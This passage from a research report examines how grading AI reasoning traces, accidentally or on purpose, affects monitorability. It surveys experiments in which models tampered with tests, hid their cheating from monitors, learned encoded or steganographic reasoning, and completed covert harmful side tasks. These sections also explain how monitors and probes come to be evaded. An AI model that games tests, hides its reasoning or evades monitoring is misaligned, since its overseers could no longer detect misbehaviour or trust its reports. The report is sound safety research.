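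The review gives the result as 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, but 1.5% times 0.1% is 1.5 × 10⁻⁵, or about one episode in 67,000. The printed figure equals 1.5% times 1%, which matches another of Redwood's scenarios, where seeing the trace changes the grader's verdict 1% of the time. Redwood considers 1% possible because OpenAI's comparison of graders with and without traces was too imprecise to rule it out.

Redwood then guesses that the whole run might have involved ten trillion tokens. Up to 1.5 billion of those would have been in episodes whose reward depended on the trace using the 1% figure, or up to 150 million using the 0.1% figure. Redwood argues that even 0.015% of a frontier run could plausibly be more reinforcement learning, on a more capable model, than almost any published experiment on how quickly training damages monitorability.

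Yan and Hewitt's experiments did not penalise traces, but they indicate the scale of academic work. Their longest runs had 102,400 attempts (800 steps, 16 tasks per step and eight attempts per task) of at most 8,192 tokens each, or at most 840 million tokens in total. Their shortest runs had at most 126 million. Redwood's figure of 1.5 billion tokens exceeds the maximum for any of these runs, but the corrected figure of 150 million falls between the two maximums. The tenfold error therefore weakens the argument for the power-seeking scenario, but not for the 1% scenario.

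The argument also depends on how a weak effect in a large run compares with a strong effect in a small one. Redwood assumes the relation is linear. If the standard deviation of the trace's effect on the reward is 1/10,000 of the standard deviation of the whole reward, then N episodes should change the trace about as much as N/10,000 episodes in which the trace accounts for all of the variation in reward. Redwood says one would expect this from plain policy gradients with small learning rates. It knows of no strong evidence against the assumption, but says frontier training teams probably know much more.

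For rare statements, this rule gives a different answer from counting penalised episodes. If a penalty of one standard deviation falls on 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ of episodes, its effect has a standard deviation of √(1.5 × 10⁻⁵), or about 0.4% of the total. Linear scaling by standard deviation would then treat the leak as equal to 0.4% of the run, over 250 times the share of episodes penalised. The toy model supports counting episodes, since the number and size of the penalties determine how far a rare statement fades.

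The effect of a given number of tokens also depends on how much each episode changes the weights. If the average episode has 10,000 tokens, ten trillion tokens make a billion episodes. In the toy model with ηd = 0.01, the mention rate in Redwood's power-seeking scenario would then fall from 0.1% to less than 0.001%. But large runs usually average each update over many more episodes than small experiments do. If the batch is a thousand times larger and the step size is the same, each episode has a thousandth of the effect, and the rate falls only from 0.1% to 0.087%.

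Some direct evidence suggests that a small leak has little effect on traces. Redwood reports that OpenAI ran several experiments in which it deliberately graded traces, and all but one exposed more samples to this pressure than the error did in any affected released model. Redwood finds this compelling for the properties OpenAI examined, such as how confident the traces sounded. It is less sure about rare admissions of misaligned goals, which might respond to training at a different speed. The toy model suggests that these admissions would respond more slowly than common properties under equal penalties. A leak could probably have removed them while leaving common properties unchanged only if the grader reacted to them much more strongly. Redwood thinks serious damage is unlikely.

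### What outsiders cannot calculate

For the affected models at both companies, outsiders know roughly what share of episodes had graders that could see the reasoning trace. They do not know how many episodes there were, or how often the traces in those episodes contained admissions, plans or other text that would change a score. They also don't know the training details that determine the strength of each penalty: the algorithm, the batch size, the learning rate, whether rewards were divided by their spread, and whether training also penalized moving away from the reference model.

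OpenAI's grader comparison puts an upper limit on the average effect of the trace on the score. Redwood suggests a more useful figure, the average difference between the rewards with and without access to the trace, divided by the standard deviation of the reward. That would combine the second and third factors, m and d, into one number, which outsiders could multiply by the share of episodes exposed. A large penalty on a very rare statement could still go unnoticed in this average, so a developer would also need to search for the episodes with the largest differences.

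A developer with complete records could also use the Price equation to estimate the pressure on each kind of statement at different stages of the run. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood, introduces a related framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common.

### Errors near the end of training

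In the toy model, the final mention rate depends only on the total of η·e·d over the run, so a thousand exposed episodes have the same effect at the start as at the end. Redwood Research, however, took the small Opus 4.6 exposure seriously partly because it came so late.

Timing matters if later training tends to undo the change. This could happen if mentioning the fact helps the model solve its tasks, so that ordinary rewards bring the mentions back once the exposure stops. Suppose half of any remaining shift in the log-odds disappears during each further tenth of the run. About 3% of a shift made at the midpoint would remain in the released model, compared with at least 93% of a shift made during the last hundredth.

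The model may also have changed by the time a late error occurs. If training has made it more likely to cheat and to write about cheating, the exposed grader has more such statements to penalise, and m is higher than it was at the start. But developers often lower the learning rate towards the end of a run. If the last stage used a tenth of the earlier rate, each penalty would have about a tenth of the effect, which could cancel much of the added effect of a late error.

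## What models learn when visible bad reasoning costs them reward

Researchers have also deliberately graded traces to see what models learn. In several experiments, models kept cheating but their traces stopped revealing it, which is called obfuscation. In others, the traces stayed informative. The outcome seems to depend most on how strong the pressure on the trace is and whether cheating still earns reward when the trace has to look innocent.

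### OpenAI's coding experiments

Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI gave the first demonstration in March 2025, in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. They began with the GPT-4o monitor described earlier, which did not affect the reward. During training, the frontier model being monitored discovered two tricks that worked in nearly every coding task. One ended the program before all the tests had run, and the other skipped tests by raising an exception. Both were easy to find afterwards with a text search, so the researchers could check how many cases the monitor had caught.

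The monitor caught 95% of these episodes when it had the trace, actions and outputs, and 60% when it had only the actions and outputs. The gap was widest for the early exit, where it caught 93% with the trace and 40% without it.

Baker and colleagues then made the monitor's verdict part of the reward, using a less advanced reasoning model and tasks in which cheating was easy. They instructed the model in the prompt not to edit the tests, but did not prevent it from doing so. An episode counted as cheating if every test passed with the model's edits but at least one failed after the researchers restored the original tests. The monitor read only the trace.

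When the reward depended only on passing the tests, the model cheated more as training went on. By about halfway, the same unchanged monitor caught nearly all of the cheating because the model wrote its plans more openly in its reasoning.

In every episode of a separate run, the model had to pass the tests without setting off the monitor. It wrote more genuine solutions and cheated less than before, but it still cheated at a significant rate, and the monitor now caught almost none of it. In a typical trace, the model considered several sensible ways to fix the code, then edited a test so that it would pass.

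The harm took time to appear. Baker and colleagues let both models retry a task up to 32 times, until the monitor accepted a trace. With these retries, the penalised model at first produced more genuine solutions than the other model and cheated no more often. About a quarter of the way through training, its rate of accepted cheating began to climb quickly, while the other model's stayed low. A developer with an independent measure of cheating could stop training before that point, but most real tasks have no such measure. Without one, a developer would see only that the monitor was raising fewer alarms.

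These were simple cheats, and a monitor that also had access to the actions could have detected the edited test. Baker and colleagues think complex cheating would be harder without writing the plan down, though they expect it to become less difficult as models improve.

### When a reward on the trace conflicts with the task

Later studies disagreed about how easily this happens. Some models learned to hide their reasoning under pressure and others did not. Kaufmann, Lindner and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned, Orthogonal or In-Conflict*, proposed a way to predict the outcome before training. They split the reward for an episode with trace c and output o into two parts:

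R = R_output(o) + R_trace(c)

The output reward shapes the computation that the model does, since the model has to reach a high-scoring answer somehow. The trace reward acts only on the words. The framework assumes that the trace is transparent at first, because models tend to write down the critical steps of a hard problem in ordinary language. It then asks whether the words that earn a high trace reward can still describe the computation that earns a high output reward. The two rewards can be:

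- **In conflict**, if no high-scoring trace can describe the necessary computation. In OpenAI's experiment, the best-paid strategy was to tamper with the tests, but a trace that described the tampering would set off the monitor.
- **Orthogonal**, if at least one trace can both score well and describe the computation. A reward for writing in capital letters is an example, since a model can announce in capitals that it is about to cheat.
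- **Aligned**, if writing a high-scoring trace leads the model to do computation that improves its output. A reward for sound steps in a proof may work this way.

Kaufmann and colleagues predicted that training would damage monitorability only when the rewards for the output and the reasoning trace conflicted. They tested this on two tasks, training models with different pairs of these rewards. In one task, the model wrote code with a backdoor (a deliberately hidden weakness), and the monitor looked for reasoning about the backdoor. In the other, the model tracked a series of coin flips to work out the coin's final state, and the monitor looked for reasoning about the coin. They used both ordinary reinforcement learning and an in-context version, in which a model adapts to feedback in its prompt without changing its weights.

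The predictions held on both tasks. Monitorability collapsed when the rewards were in conflict and stayed high when they were orthogonal or aligned. In the coin task, for example, one length penalty was in conflict because it pushed the model to use abbreviations that obscured what it was reasoning about. Conflicting rewards were also considerably harder for the models to learn from. Kaufmann and colleagues think this is because models have a strong tendency to reason openly, which only strong pressure can overcome. That would explain why models in some earlier experiments didn't hide their reasoning even when they had an incentive to.

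Length penalties offer a further test, because a short trace has room for some kinds of disclosure but not others. In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters to reason more briefly, using 2,223 competition maths problems and three kinds of length pressure. They then added a misleading influence to other questions, such as a remark that most of the user's colleagues favoured a particular diagnosis, and checked whether a monitor could tell from the trace that the influence had changed the answer. The monitor usually could, even when the traces had become much shorter, and monitorability suffered only under very heavy compression.

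This fits the framework well. A model can admit in one sentence that a user's opinion influenced it, so a moderate length penalty does not conflict with the admission. Following a long series of coin flips takes many steps, so less can be cut before the record becomes unclear. But the framework does not obviously predict that the drop in monitorability would depend on how much training had shortened a model's traces rather than on their final length. One model could write longer traces than another and still be much less monitorable.

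### Which class an accidental grader falls into

If a grader's score never depends on the trace, as with simple code that checks whether a file was renamed, giving the grader access to the trace puts no direct pressure on what the model writes there. Code that searches the whole record, including the trace, for the correct answer would reward a trace for mentioning it. That reward is probably orthogonal to whether the trace is accurate, since a trace can mention the answer and still describe how the model got there.

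A preference model that penalizes talk of cheating is more worrying, but whether it conflicts with the task reward also depends on the task. Suppose a model has to fill a spreadsheet with figures from fifty documents. If the task grader cannot tell invented figures from real ones, inventing them is an easy way to get a high score, but a trace that admits it will lose points with the preference model. The two rewards are then in conflict. If the task grader checks each figure against the documents, inventing figures doesn't raise the score. The best strategy is to do the work, and an accurate description of that work contains nothing for the preference model to penalize. The preference model is then harmless, at least for monitoring this kind of cheating.

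A preference model may also respond to several features at once. It might favour tidy formatting (orthogonal), correct intermediate steps (aligned) and the absence of any mention of shortcuts (in conflict wherever shortcuts earn reward). A developer that discovers an exposure therefore cannot give the grader one classification for all environments. For each affected environment, it has to ask whether a model could earn a high reward by doing something that the grader would penalise if the trace described it. Anthropic's checks missed some opportunities for reward hacking, so its exposed environments could well have included some where this was possible.

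The framework focuses on reasoning that the model needs for its task, which leaves a gap. Suppose a model's trace occasionally includes a remark that it would like more power, and the remark doesn't help solve the problem. A trace without the remark can score well and still describe all the necessary computation, so the framework would class a penalty on the remark as orthogonal. But training could still remove the remark, as in the toy model of a fading statement, and a monitor would lose evidence about the model's goals. Passing the framework's test is therefore good evidence that a model will still have to write down the steps of a complicated cheat, but poor evidence that it will still mention its goals when the task doesn't require it.

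Some researchers still propose deliberate grading of this kind. *One Model, Two Modes* (2026) describes a safety method for models that take images as well as text. On harmful requests, a safe response earns 0.6 points, but unsafe content in the trace subtracts 1 point, so a safe response that follows an unsafe trace scores −0.4. Refusing a harmful request rarely requires harmful reasoning, so the two rewards probably don't conflict. The method might make the reasoning itself safer, but it might also teach a model to leave harmful inclinations out of the trace, where its developer would want to see them.

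### Longer training and stronger penalties

In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) tracked how obfuscation developed in 7-billion-parameter models. In every episode, part of the reward depended on a monitor that read the trace and judged whether the model was cheating. One task was to write short Python programs. Two visible tests determined the task reward, and a third, hidden test showed whether the program worked more generally. The researchers first trained the model briefly on examples of cheating to make sure it would try to cheat.

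The model cheated less for about 400 of the 1,500 training steps, then went back to cheating, with traces that misled the monitor. OpenAI had seen a similar sequence, in which pressure on the trace first improved behaviour and later hid misbehaviour.

In two other tasks, by contrast, the traces stopped revealing the cheating even when the reward depended only on the output. In one, which ran for 2,000 steps, the grader accepted any negative number as the answer to a hard maths problem. In the other, which ran for 1,000, the model translated mathematical statements into the formal language Lean, and the grader checked only whether the result compiled. Adding the monitor to the reward slowed the spread of cheating but made the obfuscation start sooner and go further. Yan and Hewitt also found that pressure on outputs alone can reduce monitorability. A developer that finds uninformative traces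 after an exposure therefore cannot assume that the exposure caused them.

The obfuscated traces were easy to read. Anwar and colleagues had another language model rate them from 0 to 4 on two measures from *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*: legibility, which is how easily a person could follow the reasoning, and coverage, which is how completely the reasoning leads to the answer. Legibility was above 3.9 in every condition. On the maths problems, coverage rose from 2.1 without the monitor in the reward to 3.3 with it, even though the monitor became less accurate. Training pressure on a trace can evidently make it look more complete while making it less useful for catching cheating.

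Anwar and colleagues largely prevented this by adding a reward for traces that make the output more predictable. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that further training can also make a monitor more useful on a model that has already learned to evade monitoring.

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied how strong a penalty has to be before a model learns to evade a monitor. Their 4-billion-parameter model wrote no reasoning trace, so the penalty put pressure on its outputs. It trained for 400 steps, with 256 attempts per step, on coding problems in which it could overwrite the tests. The monitors were either language models that read the output or probes, which are small classifiers that read the model's internal activity. Wong and colleagues varied the size of the penalty, the threshold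 for an alarm and whether the penalty grew with the monitor's suspicion score, and they ran each version with ten random seeds.

Stronger and more frequent penalties suppressed cheating better, but with probes they also produced more evasion. The penalty's share of the early reward correlated much more strongly with the rate of cheating (−0.65) than with evasion (0.24 in magnitude). Light, infrequent penalties did not reduce cheating, and the model learned to cheat without learning to evade the monitor first or at the same time. If traces behave like outputs in this respect, that is mildly reassuring about small leaks, where penalties are infrequent by definition.

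In three of Wong and colleagues' runs, the accuracy of the language-model judge used in training fell by 43%. The accuracy of three other judges not used in training fell by 30% to 34% on the same outputs. They caution that stronger judges or better prompts might have done better. An accidental grader is usually not the monitor a developer relies on after release, but a model that learns to satisfy the grader may still make the monitor less accurate.

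### Near-zero readings that mean nothing

A model can stop setting off a monitor because it has stopped cheating or because the monitor no longer detects the cheating. In *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, Zhou and Tao (2026) found both outcomes in training runs that differed only in their random seed. They trained Llama 3.1 8B for 120 steps on short Python problems. One visible test determined the task reward, and held-out tests showed whether the program worked. The model usually cheated by writing the visible test's expected answer directly into the program.

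Zhou and Tao reasoned that a model that cheats this way can settle on its answer before doing any real reasoning. Two of their monitors therefore tested for early answers instead of judging the wording of the trace. Each monitor cut the trace off partway and had a frozen copy of the model answer four times from that point. One did this at five points in the trace, and the other only at the quarter mark. Every episode received a suspicion score, which was higher the more often the copy gave the model's final answer. Training penalised episodes that scored above the average of eight attempts at the same problem.

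Both monitors had passed a check beforehand. Given one episode with cheating and one without, one monitor ranked the cheating episode as more suspicious about 75% of the time and the other about 73%, compared with 50% for guessing.

At the end of training, the median suspicion score was exactly zero in all six runs, three for each monitor. Yet the model cheated in 9% to 16% of episodes in three of the runs and in 88% to 94% in the other three. In the three high-cheating runs, the models had learned to settle on the answer later in the trace, past the point where the monitor could detect it. Average suspicion was no more helpful than the median, since among the three runs with the quarter-mark monitor, it was lowest in the one with by far the most cheating.

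Their third monitor, a probe, failed because the software read the model's internal activity at the wrong position during training. The probe had passed the same check when it read that activity at the end of the program, but in training it was read later, after an added question about whether the model had responded truthfully. Its score there was practically zero from the first recorded step, and the model cheated at least 95% of the time in all three runs. As with trace exposure, the scoring code read the wrong input, and training continued normally despite the error.

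Zhou and Tao acknowledge that their method made a zero score easy to reach. Only attempts above the group's average lost points, so the pressure always favoured settling later and never rewarded honest work itself. They also used very little of the usual penalty for moving away from a reference model. Their work builds on *The Obfuscation Atlas*, an earlier 2026 study by Taufeeque and colleagues, which found that cheating and evasion were common when this penalty was low, and that honest behaviour appeared when both it and the penalty for detection were high enough. Three runs per monitor are too few to show how often each outcome occurs, but they do show that models with a zero score can behave very differently. Only the held-out tests, which did not depend on the trace, revealed those differences.

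### From constant pressure to a small leak

In all the experiments above that have published designs, the grading applied throughout training, whereas the accidental leaks affected a small share of much larger runs.

| Study or model | Model size | Share of episodes scored | Length of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues | Non-frontier OpenAI model | All | Accepted cheating rose from about 25% of the way through |
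| Anwar and colleagues | 7 billion | All | 1,000 to 2,000 steps |
| Zhou and Tao | 8 billion | All | 120 steps |
| Lewis-Lim and colleagues | 4 to 8 billion | All, for length | 2,223 distinct problems |
| Wong and colleagues | 4 billion | All, on outputs | 400 steps in the coding task |
| Mythos Preview | Not public | About 8% (April figure) | Not public |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | Not public | 1.5% | Not public |

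The rewards in Wong and colleagues' coding task can show how the incentive to cheat changes when a monitor scores only some episodes. A program that compiles and passes the tests earns 3.5 points. An honest attempt earns about 1.55 on average, because the model solves only about 35% of the problems. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of cheating, wrongly flags 10% of honest attempts and subtracts 3 points for each flag. If it scores every episode, cheating earns 0.8 points on average and honest work earns 1.25. If it scores a random 8% of episodes, cheating earns 3.28 and honest work earns 1.53. By the same arithmetic, cheating earns more than honest work whenever the monitor scores fewer than about 81% of episodes.

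An evenly spread leak of 8% would therefore do little to discourage cheating, but it would still slightly favour cheating that the grader misses. In this example, a model that always escaped detection would gain 0.22 points per episode at 8% exposure and 0.04 at 1.5%, compared with 2.7 when the monitor scores everything. The models in the OpenAI and Python experiments first cheated less, then learned to conceal their cheating. Under a small leak, one would expect a slow drift from open to concealed cheating without that initial drop, so a developer watching the rate of cheating would see nothing unusual.

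Real leaks, though, tend to be concentrated in particular environments. If the grader saw the trace in every episode of one of Mythos Preview's office tasks, the pressure within that task was as constant as in the experiments, whatever the overall share of such episodes. A model can easily tell an office task from a maths problem, so it could learn to write guarded traces in one and open traces in the other. The overall share would then greatly understate the effect on the office task. Group relative policy optimization could strengthen the effect when every attempt in a group cheats successfully, because it can then turn a slight penalty for admitting the cheating in one attempt into a large one.

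It is also unclear how well the published experiments apply to larger training runs. If GPT-5.4 Thinking's run had a billion episodes, as in the earlier illustration, a 1.5% leak would affect 15 million of them, nearly 150 times the number of attempts in one of Wong and colleagues' coding runs. But each episode in a large run may change the weights much less. However, Baker and colleagues expect more capable models to be better at complex cheating without a readable trace, and the openly described models in these experiments had at most 8 billion parameters.

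OpenAI's tests of deliberate grading come closer to the real case, but they examined properties such as how confident a trace sounded. A model can usually change such properties without hiding what it is doing. Redwood Research would like OpenAI to repeat the tests with rarer and more sensitive content, such as occasional mentions of misaligned goals.

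## Whether reasoning traces come to carry hidden codes

When a model keeps taking a shortcut but stops mentioning it in its reasoning trace, the trace may leave the shortcut out (omission) or still contain the plan in a form that the monitor doesn't notice (steganography).

Steganography, or hiding a code in the trace, would be worse for monitoring than omission. A model that omits a topic from its trace has to reason about it within single forward passes (each a pass through the network's layers that produces one token). Anthropic relied on this limit when it assessed Claude Mythos Preview, arguing that the trace probably doesn't help the model think about whatever it leaves out. With a hidden code, a model could plan a long sabotage in writing while its monitor read a harmless discussion of something else.

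In *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision*, Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues (2025) call a trace steganographic if the monitor fails to detect the reasoning and the particular tokens in the trace help the model solve the task. An empty trace meets only the first condition. The first condition also depends on the monitor, so the same trace can be steganographic to a keyword search but not to a person.

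### Penalties on particular words

Skaf and colleagues trained small models on tasks that are much easier to solve with a reasoning trace. They rewarded correct answers and penalized forbidden strings in the trace, without telling the models to use a code.

In one task, a 3-billion-parameter model was told which side of a coin was up and whether each later flip had changed it, then had to name the final side. A correct answer earned 1 point. The forbidden strings were "Heads" and "Tails", with shorter forms of them added later. The penalty for a weighted count of n forbidden strings was 1 − e^(−0.075n) points, or about 0.07 for a count of 1 and 0.53 for a count of 10. Responses of 30 tokens or fewer lost 2 points, which stopped the model from omitting the reasoning trace.

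In a successful run, the model wrote "R" and "L" for heads and tails. To test whether it used these letters to reason, Skaf and colleagues started the trace themselves and gave one of the letters as the result of the first flip, whatever the true result was. Accuracy fell from 98% to 56% with one letter and 55% with the other. It stayed at 98% when they started the trace without a letter. A letter chosen in advance should be wrong about half the time, so a model that relies on it should score near 50%.

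Only one of the three final runs converged on a high-scoring solution within six hours, despite extensive tuning. Training went faster when the prompt suggested a code or when the researchers added coded solutions to the training data. Finding a code at all seems to have been the hard part, since reinforcement learning can only strengthen what the model already writes occasionally. In a multiplication task, where ordinary language offers many substitutes, the model found them easily, for example writing "times" when the multiplication sign was forbidden.

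The third task tested whether the habit would spread to names that never appeared in training. A 7-billion-parameter model answered questions about what characters in a story knew or believed, and lost reward for writing certain characters' names in its trace. In the test stories, the model soon used fewer of the new names too, and replaced them with nicknames, initials or neutral nouns. Its task scores stayed roughly constant.

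So the model had learned to avoid names in general, but there is less evidence that it had learned a general code. Skaf and colleagues identified the substitutes by hand, and they report the test with forced letters only for the coin task. Some of their examples look more like confusion than code. In one, the model treats a character's name as a typing error and answers the question about somebody else.

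Even general avoidance matters after a trace exposure. In the toy model of a fading statement, penalising common remarks removes a rare one much faster if the avoidance generalises to it, and here the avoidance generalised to names that the grader had never penalised.

### Hiding a message and reasoning in disguise

Anyone reading a coin trace full of R's and L's can work out what they mean. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) therefore defines steganography more strictly, as text that reads like normal language about something else while the model computes with it. Reusing words in a constructed language doesn't count.

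In steganographic reasoning, a model has to work through a problem inside text that appears to be about another subject. Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026), in *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*, knew of no earlier experiment that had shown this. They compared it with two simpler skills. One is hiding a message, where the model is given information and conceals it in ordinary text. The other is encoded reasoning, where the model works through a problem in illegible text without trying to make it look innocent.

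The researchers switched off the models' reasoning traces and tested all three skills in the output, so that poor control over the trace could not explain a failure. In the steganographic condition, a model answered an ordinary question while keeping track of a hidden sequence of changes in the same text. GPT-5-mini then rated how suspicious the answer looked.

| Way of teaching | Hidden messages | Encoded reasoning | Steganographic reasoning |
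|---|---|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt, eight models | Several models succeeded | Helped only GPT-5.5 | Helped no model |
| Reinforcement learning, 35-billion-parameter model | Learned in about 100 steps | Learned almost at once | 69% of hidden values correct after 760 steps (chance is 50%) |
| Training on worked examples, six models | 300 to 2,100 steps | Under 200 steps | 900 to 10,200 steps in 6 of 11 cases, not learned in the other 5 |

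The models that failed usually got the first few hidden values right but did no better than chance on the rest. Schulz and colleagues think these models worked out the early values internally and merely wrote them down. They suggest the full skill is hard because, in a single forward pass, the model has to read its last hidden value, update it, encode the result and continue the innocent text.

The one exception was GPT-5.5 when the visible task was a packing puzzle that called for many arbitrary choices. It gave the right hidden answer 92% of the time, compared with 46% when it had to answer immediately. None of the other eight models managed this from examples alone. With a reward for every hidden step, reinforcement learning taught the 35-billion-parameter model the skill in about 20 training steps. When only the final answer was rewarded, that model did not learn the skill, but a 397-billion-parameter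 model was answering perfectly by step 30.

That last finding is the most worrying, because ordinary training also tends to reward only the final result. However, the researchers had described a code to the model, which an accidental grader would not do. Schulz and colleagues warn that real AI agents' work is full of arbitrary choices like those in the puzzle. They also applied their strongest training methods only to models below the frontier, and in each setting the more capable models were the ones that learned.

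### Rewording the trace

A developer can look for a hidden code without knowing what it is. The paraphrase test works like this:

1. Choose problems that the model solves more often with a trace than without one.
2. Let the model write its trace, and stop it before it answers.
3. Have a language model reword the trace so that the meaning stays the same but the wording changes.
4. Put the reworded trace in place of the original and let the model continue to its answer.
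5. Compare its accuracy with its accuracy when it keeps the original trace.

If the useful information is in the ordinary meaning of the text, accuracy should hold up. If some of it is in the choice of words, the rewording should destroy it. The share of the trace's benefit that depends on wording is roughly

(A_original − A_reworded) / (A_original − A_none)

where each A is the model's accuracy with that kind of trace. For example, if a model solves 40% of problems without a trace, 80% with its own and 70% with a reworded one, a quarter of the benefit has gone. That would not prove that the model used a code, because the paraphraser may have dropped a digit or muddled a step.

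Anthropic found that rewording Mythos Preview's reasoning traces did not reduce its ability to solve mathematics problems. This is good evidence that the model's mathematical reasoning doesn't depend on a code in the wording. But a model can write differently in different kinds of task, so the result is only weak evidence about the computer-use and office tasks in which graders saw the traces.

The test can also miss a code that survives rewording. A paraphraser might well keep the R's and L's in a coin trace because they look like part of the content. Rare codes are also hard to detect. If a model used one in 1% of its traces, destroying it would lower accuracy by at most one percentage point. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 80% to 79% at the 5% significance level, a developer would need about 26,000 problems in each condition, or fewer if it reduced the noise by comparing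 results on the same problems.

Rewording a trace also can't reveal reasoning that the trace leaves out. In filler-token experiments, researchers replace the trace with meaningless text, such as "1 2 3" repeated many times, and check whether the model does better than when it answers immediately. Anthropic believes that Mythos Preview, like other recent Claude models, gets a limited benefit from such filler. The model apparently uses the extra forward passes to compute something unrelated to the text, and it could do the same while writing a normal trace. A reworded trace also provides extra passes, so a model could pass the paraphrase test while doing some reasoning that doesn't appear in the trace.

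Anthropic considers this hidden computation much less dangerous than a code because it has to run almost entirely in parallel, which rules out a long chain of deductions. But the company acknowledges that some harmful behaviour, such as subtly underperforming on purpose, may not need such a chain.

### Can models control their traces on request?

To hide something, a model would need some control over what it writes in its trace. CoT-Control, a set of more than 13,000 tasks published in March 2026, measures that control indirectly. Each task combines a problem from an existing benchmark with an instruction about the trace, such as avoiding certain relevant words or using only lowercase letters. The score is the share of traces that follow the instruction.

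OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reports that 13 reasoning models followed between 0.1% and 15.4% of instructions about their reasoning traces. Models often noted in the trace that they were breaking the instruction, then kept breaking it. They controlled their outputs much better: Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, followed 61.9% of instructions about its output but only 2.7% of those about its trace. Larger models had somewhat more control over their traces. Longer reasoning reduced that control, and reinforcement learning cut it by more than a factor of ten in one 7-billion-parameter model.

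According to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*, GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of the models affected by OpenAI's grading error, followed the test's instruction in only 0.3% of traces at a length of 10,000 characters, close to the 0.2% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. The error evidently didn't give the model any general skill at shaping long traces.

The training error could still have removed particular statements from the reasoning traces. CoT-Control measures whether a model can immediately obey a new instruction. A training penalty doesn't require that ability, because it gradually makes certain text less probable.

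Scores have since risen sharply. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking, 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60.9% for GPT-6 Astra in traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens. The AI Security Institute measured 48% for Sol and 93% for Astra in its own tests, and found that control still weakened considerably over longer reasoning. OpenAI is fairly confident that the rise did not involve significant direct grading of traces.

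In one of OpenAI's examples, Astra had to name the official known as the "masked man on the white horse" without thinking about the question in its trace. It wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, then answered correctly. This is better described as omission than as a hidden code, even though the text looks like a code. The question only required the model to recall a fact, and the desk and mug probably had nothing to do with the answer.

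To test for real steganographic reasoning, OpenAI gave Astra maths problems that normally took it between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve. It had to work on them secretly during a software task and hide the answer in its code. Astra could solve problems under these conditions, but a monitor that saw everything and looked for irrelevant mathematics always caught it. Sol almost completely failed at some problems that it could usually solve when they were its only task. OpenAI concludes in its *Safety overview* (2026) that the risk of undetected misbehaviour may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

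That limit is becoming less reassuring because models can do more without a trace. The AI Security Institute estimated that, without writing any reasoning, Sol has a 50% chance of solving a maths problem that takes a person 3.6 minutes. For Astra, the estimate was 30.9 minutes, though it may have seen some of the problems in training. Some misbehaviour that once required a written plan may therefore no longer need one.

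### What a leak would probably produce

A model can most easily avoid a penalty on its trace by leaving out the penalised remarks. Leaving out a remark that doesn't help with the task loses no reward. A code is worth learning only if the penalised reasoning is useful and the code saves more reward than it loses.

As a rough illustration, suppose that success at a task earns 1 point and that, in exposed episodes, the grader subtracts 0.2 points from every trace with useful but suspicious reasoning. If 1.5% of episodes are exposed, a code that always hides this reasoning from the grader gains the model an average of 0.003 points per episode. That gain is lost if the code makes the model fail more than about one extra task in 330. At 8% exposure, the limit is about one in 60. New codes are likely to be clumsy, so a small amount of exposure spread evenly over training would rarely reward one.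 But if a model uses the code only in an environment where every episode is exposed, the code increases reward as long as it causes fewer than one extra failure in five tasks.

The model would also have to get its wording past the grader. Skaf and colleagues' grader searched for forbidden strings, so changing a letter was enough. The preference models at Anthropic and the language-model graders at OpenAI could respond to a trace's meaning, so swapping letters would probably not help much. Those graders might penalise milder wording less. For example, a model could describe a forbidden workaround as a tidy way to organise the code, which requires no skill at encoding. OpenAI saw mildly euphemistic wording of this kind in some of Astra's traces, whereas Sol's traces more often included explicit statements that it was bypassing a constraint.

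A partial, unplanned penalty on reasoning traces is most likely to produce omissions, less often euphemisms, and only rarely a working code. The published experiments on grading traces support this ranking. When Anwar and colleagues included a monitor's verdict in the reward, the traces that misled the monitor remained easy to read.

Tests of Mythos Preview also suggest that it leaves information out of its reasoning traces. In SHADE-Arena, a model has to complete a long task and a harmful side task without looking suspicious to a monitor that reads its reasoning. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview succeeded about 4–5% of the time, compared with 0–3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and less than 1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In attempts with long traces, the older models nearly always mentioned the side task, while Mythos Preview's traces stayed on the main task.

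Anthropic thinks the training error may have affected this ability. The comparison can't show whether it did, because the error also affected both older models, and Mythos Preview is more capable in general. In another test, an investigator tried to get each model to reveal a secret password, and Opus 4.6 kept it best. If Mythos Preview's larger exposure to the error had made it better at keeping secrets of every kind, we would expect it to have done best.

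A paraphrase test on computer use and office tasks would be more informative. If rewording the reasoning lowered Mythos Preview's accuracy there but not in similar environments without the error, and careful checks ruled out mistakes by the paraphraser, a code would become a serious possibility. A code would also be more plausible after a leak if a frontier model learned steganographic reasoning on ordinary tasks from final scores alone, without being given a code. Schulz and colleagues could not afford large training runs on frontier models and have asked the safety teams at the leading developers to try them.

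## Other causes of uninformative reasoning, and how it passes between models

An investigator can't judge what a trace exposure did to a model without knowing what its traces would have been like without the error. The previous model's traces are weak evidence of this, because the new model differs from it in many other ways. Traces can also become less informative when training rewards only outputs, when a model is trained on an earlier model's transcripts, or when a model becomes able to solve harder problems without writing anything down.

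### How rewards on outputs reach the trace

Spillover is a change in the trace that results from rewards on the output alone. It happens because the same weights write both. The log-probability of a response is the sum of one part for the trace c and another for the output o. When the reward r depends only on the output, the update is therefore

∇J = E[r(q, o) ∇ log π(c | q)] + E[r(q, o) ∇ log π(o | c, q)]

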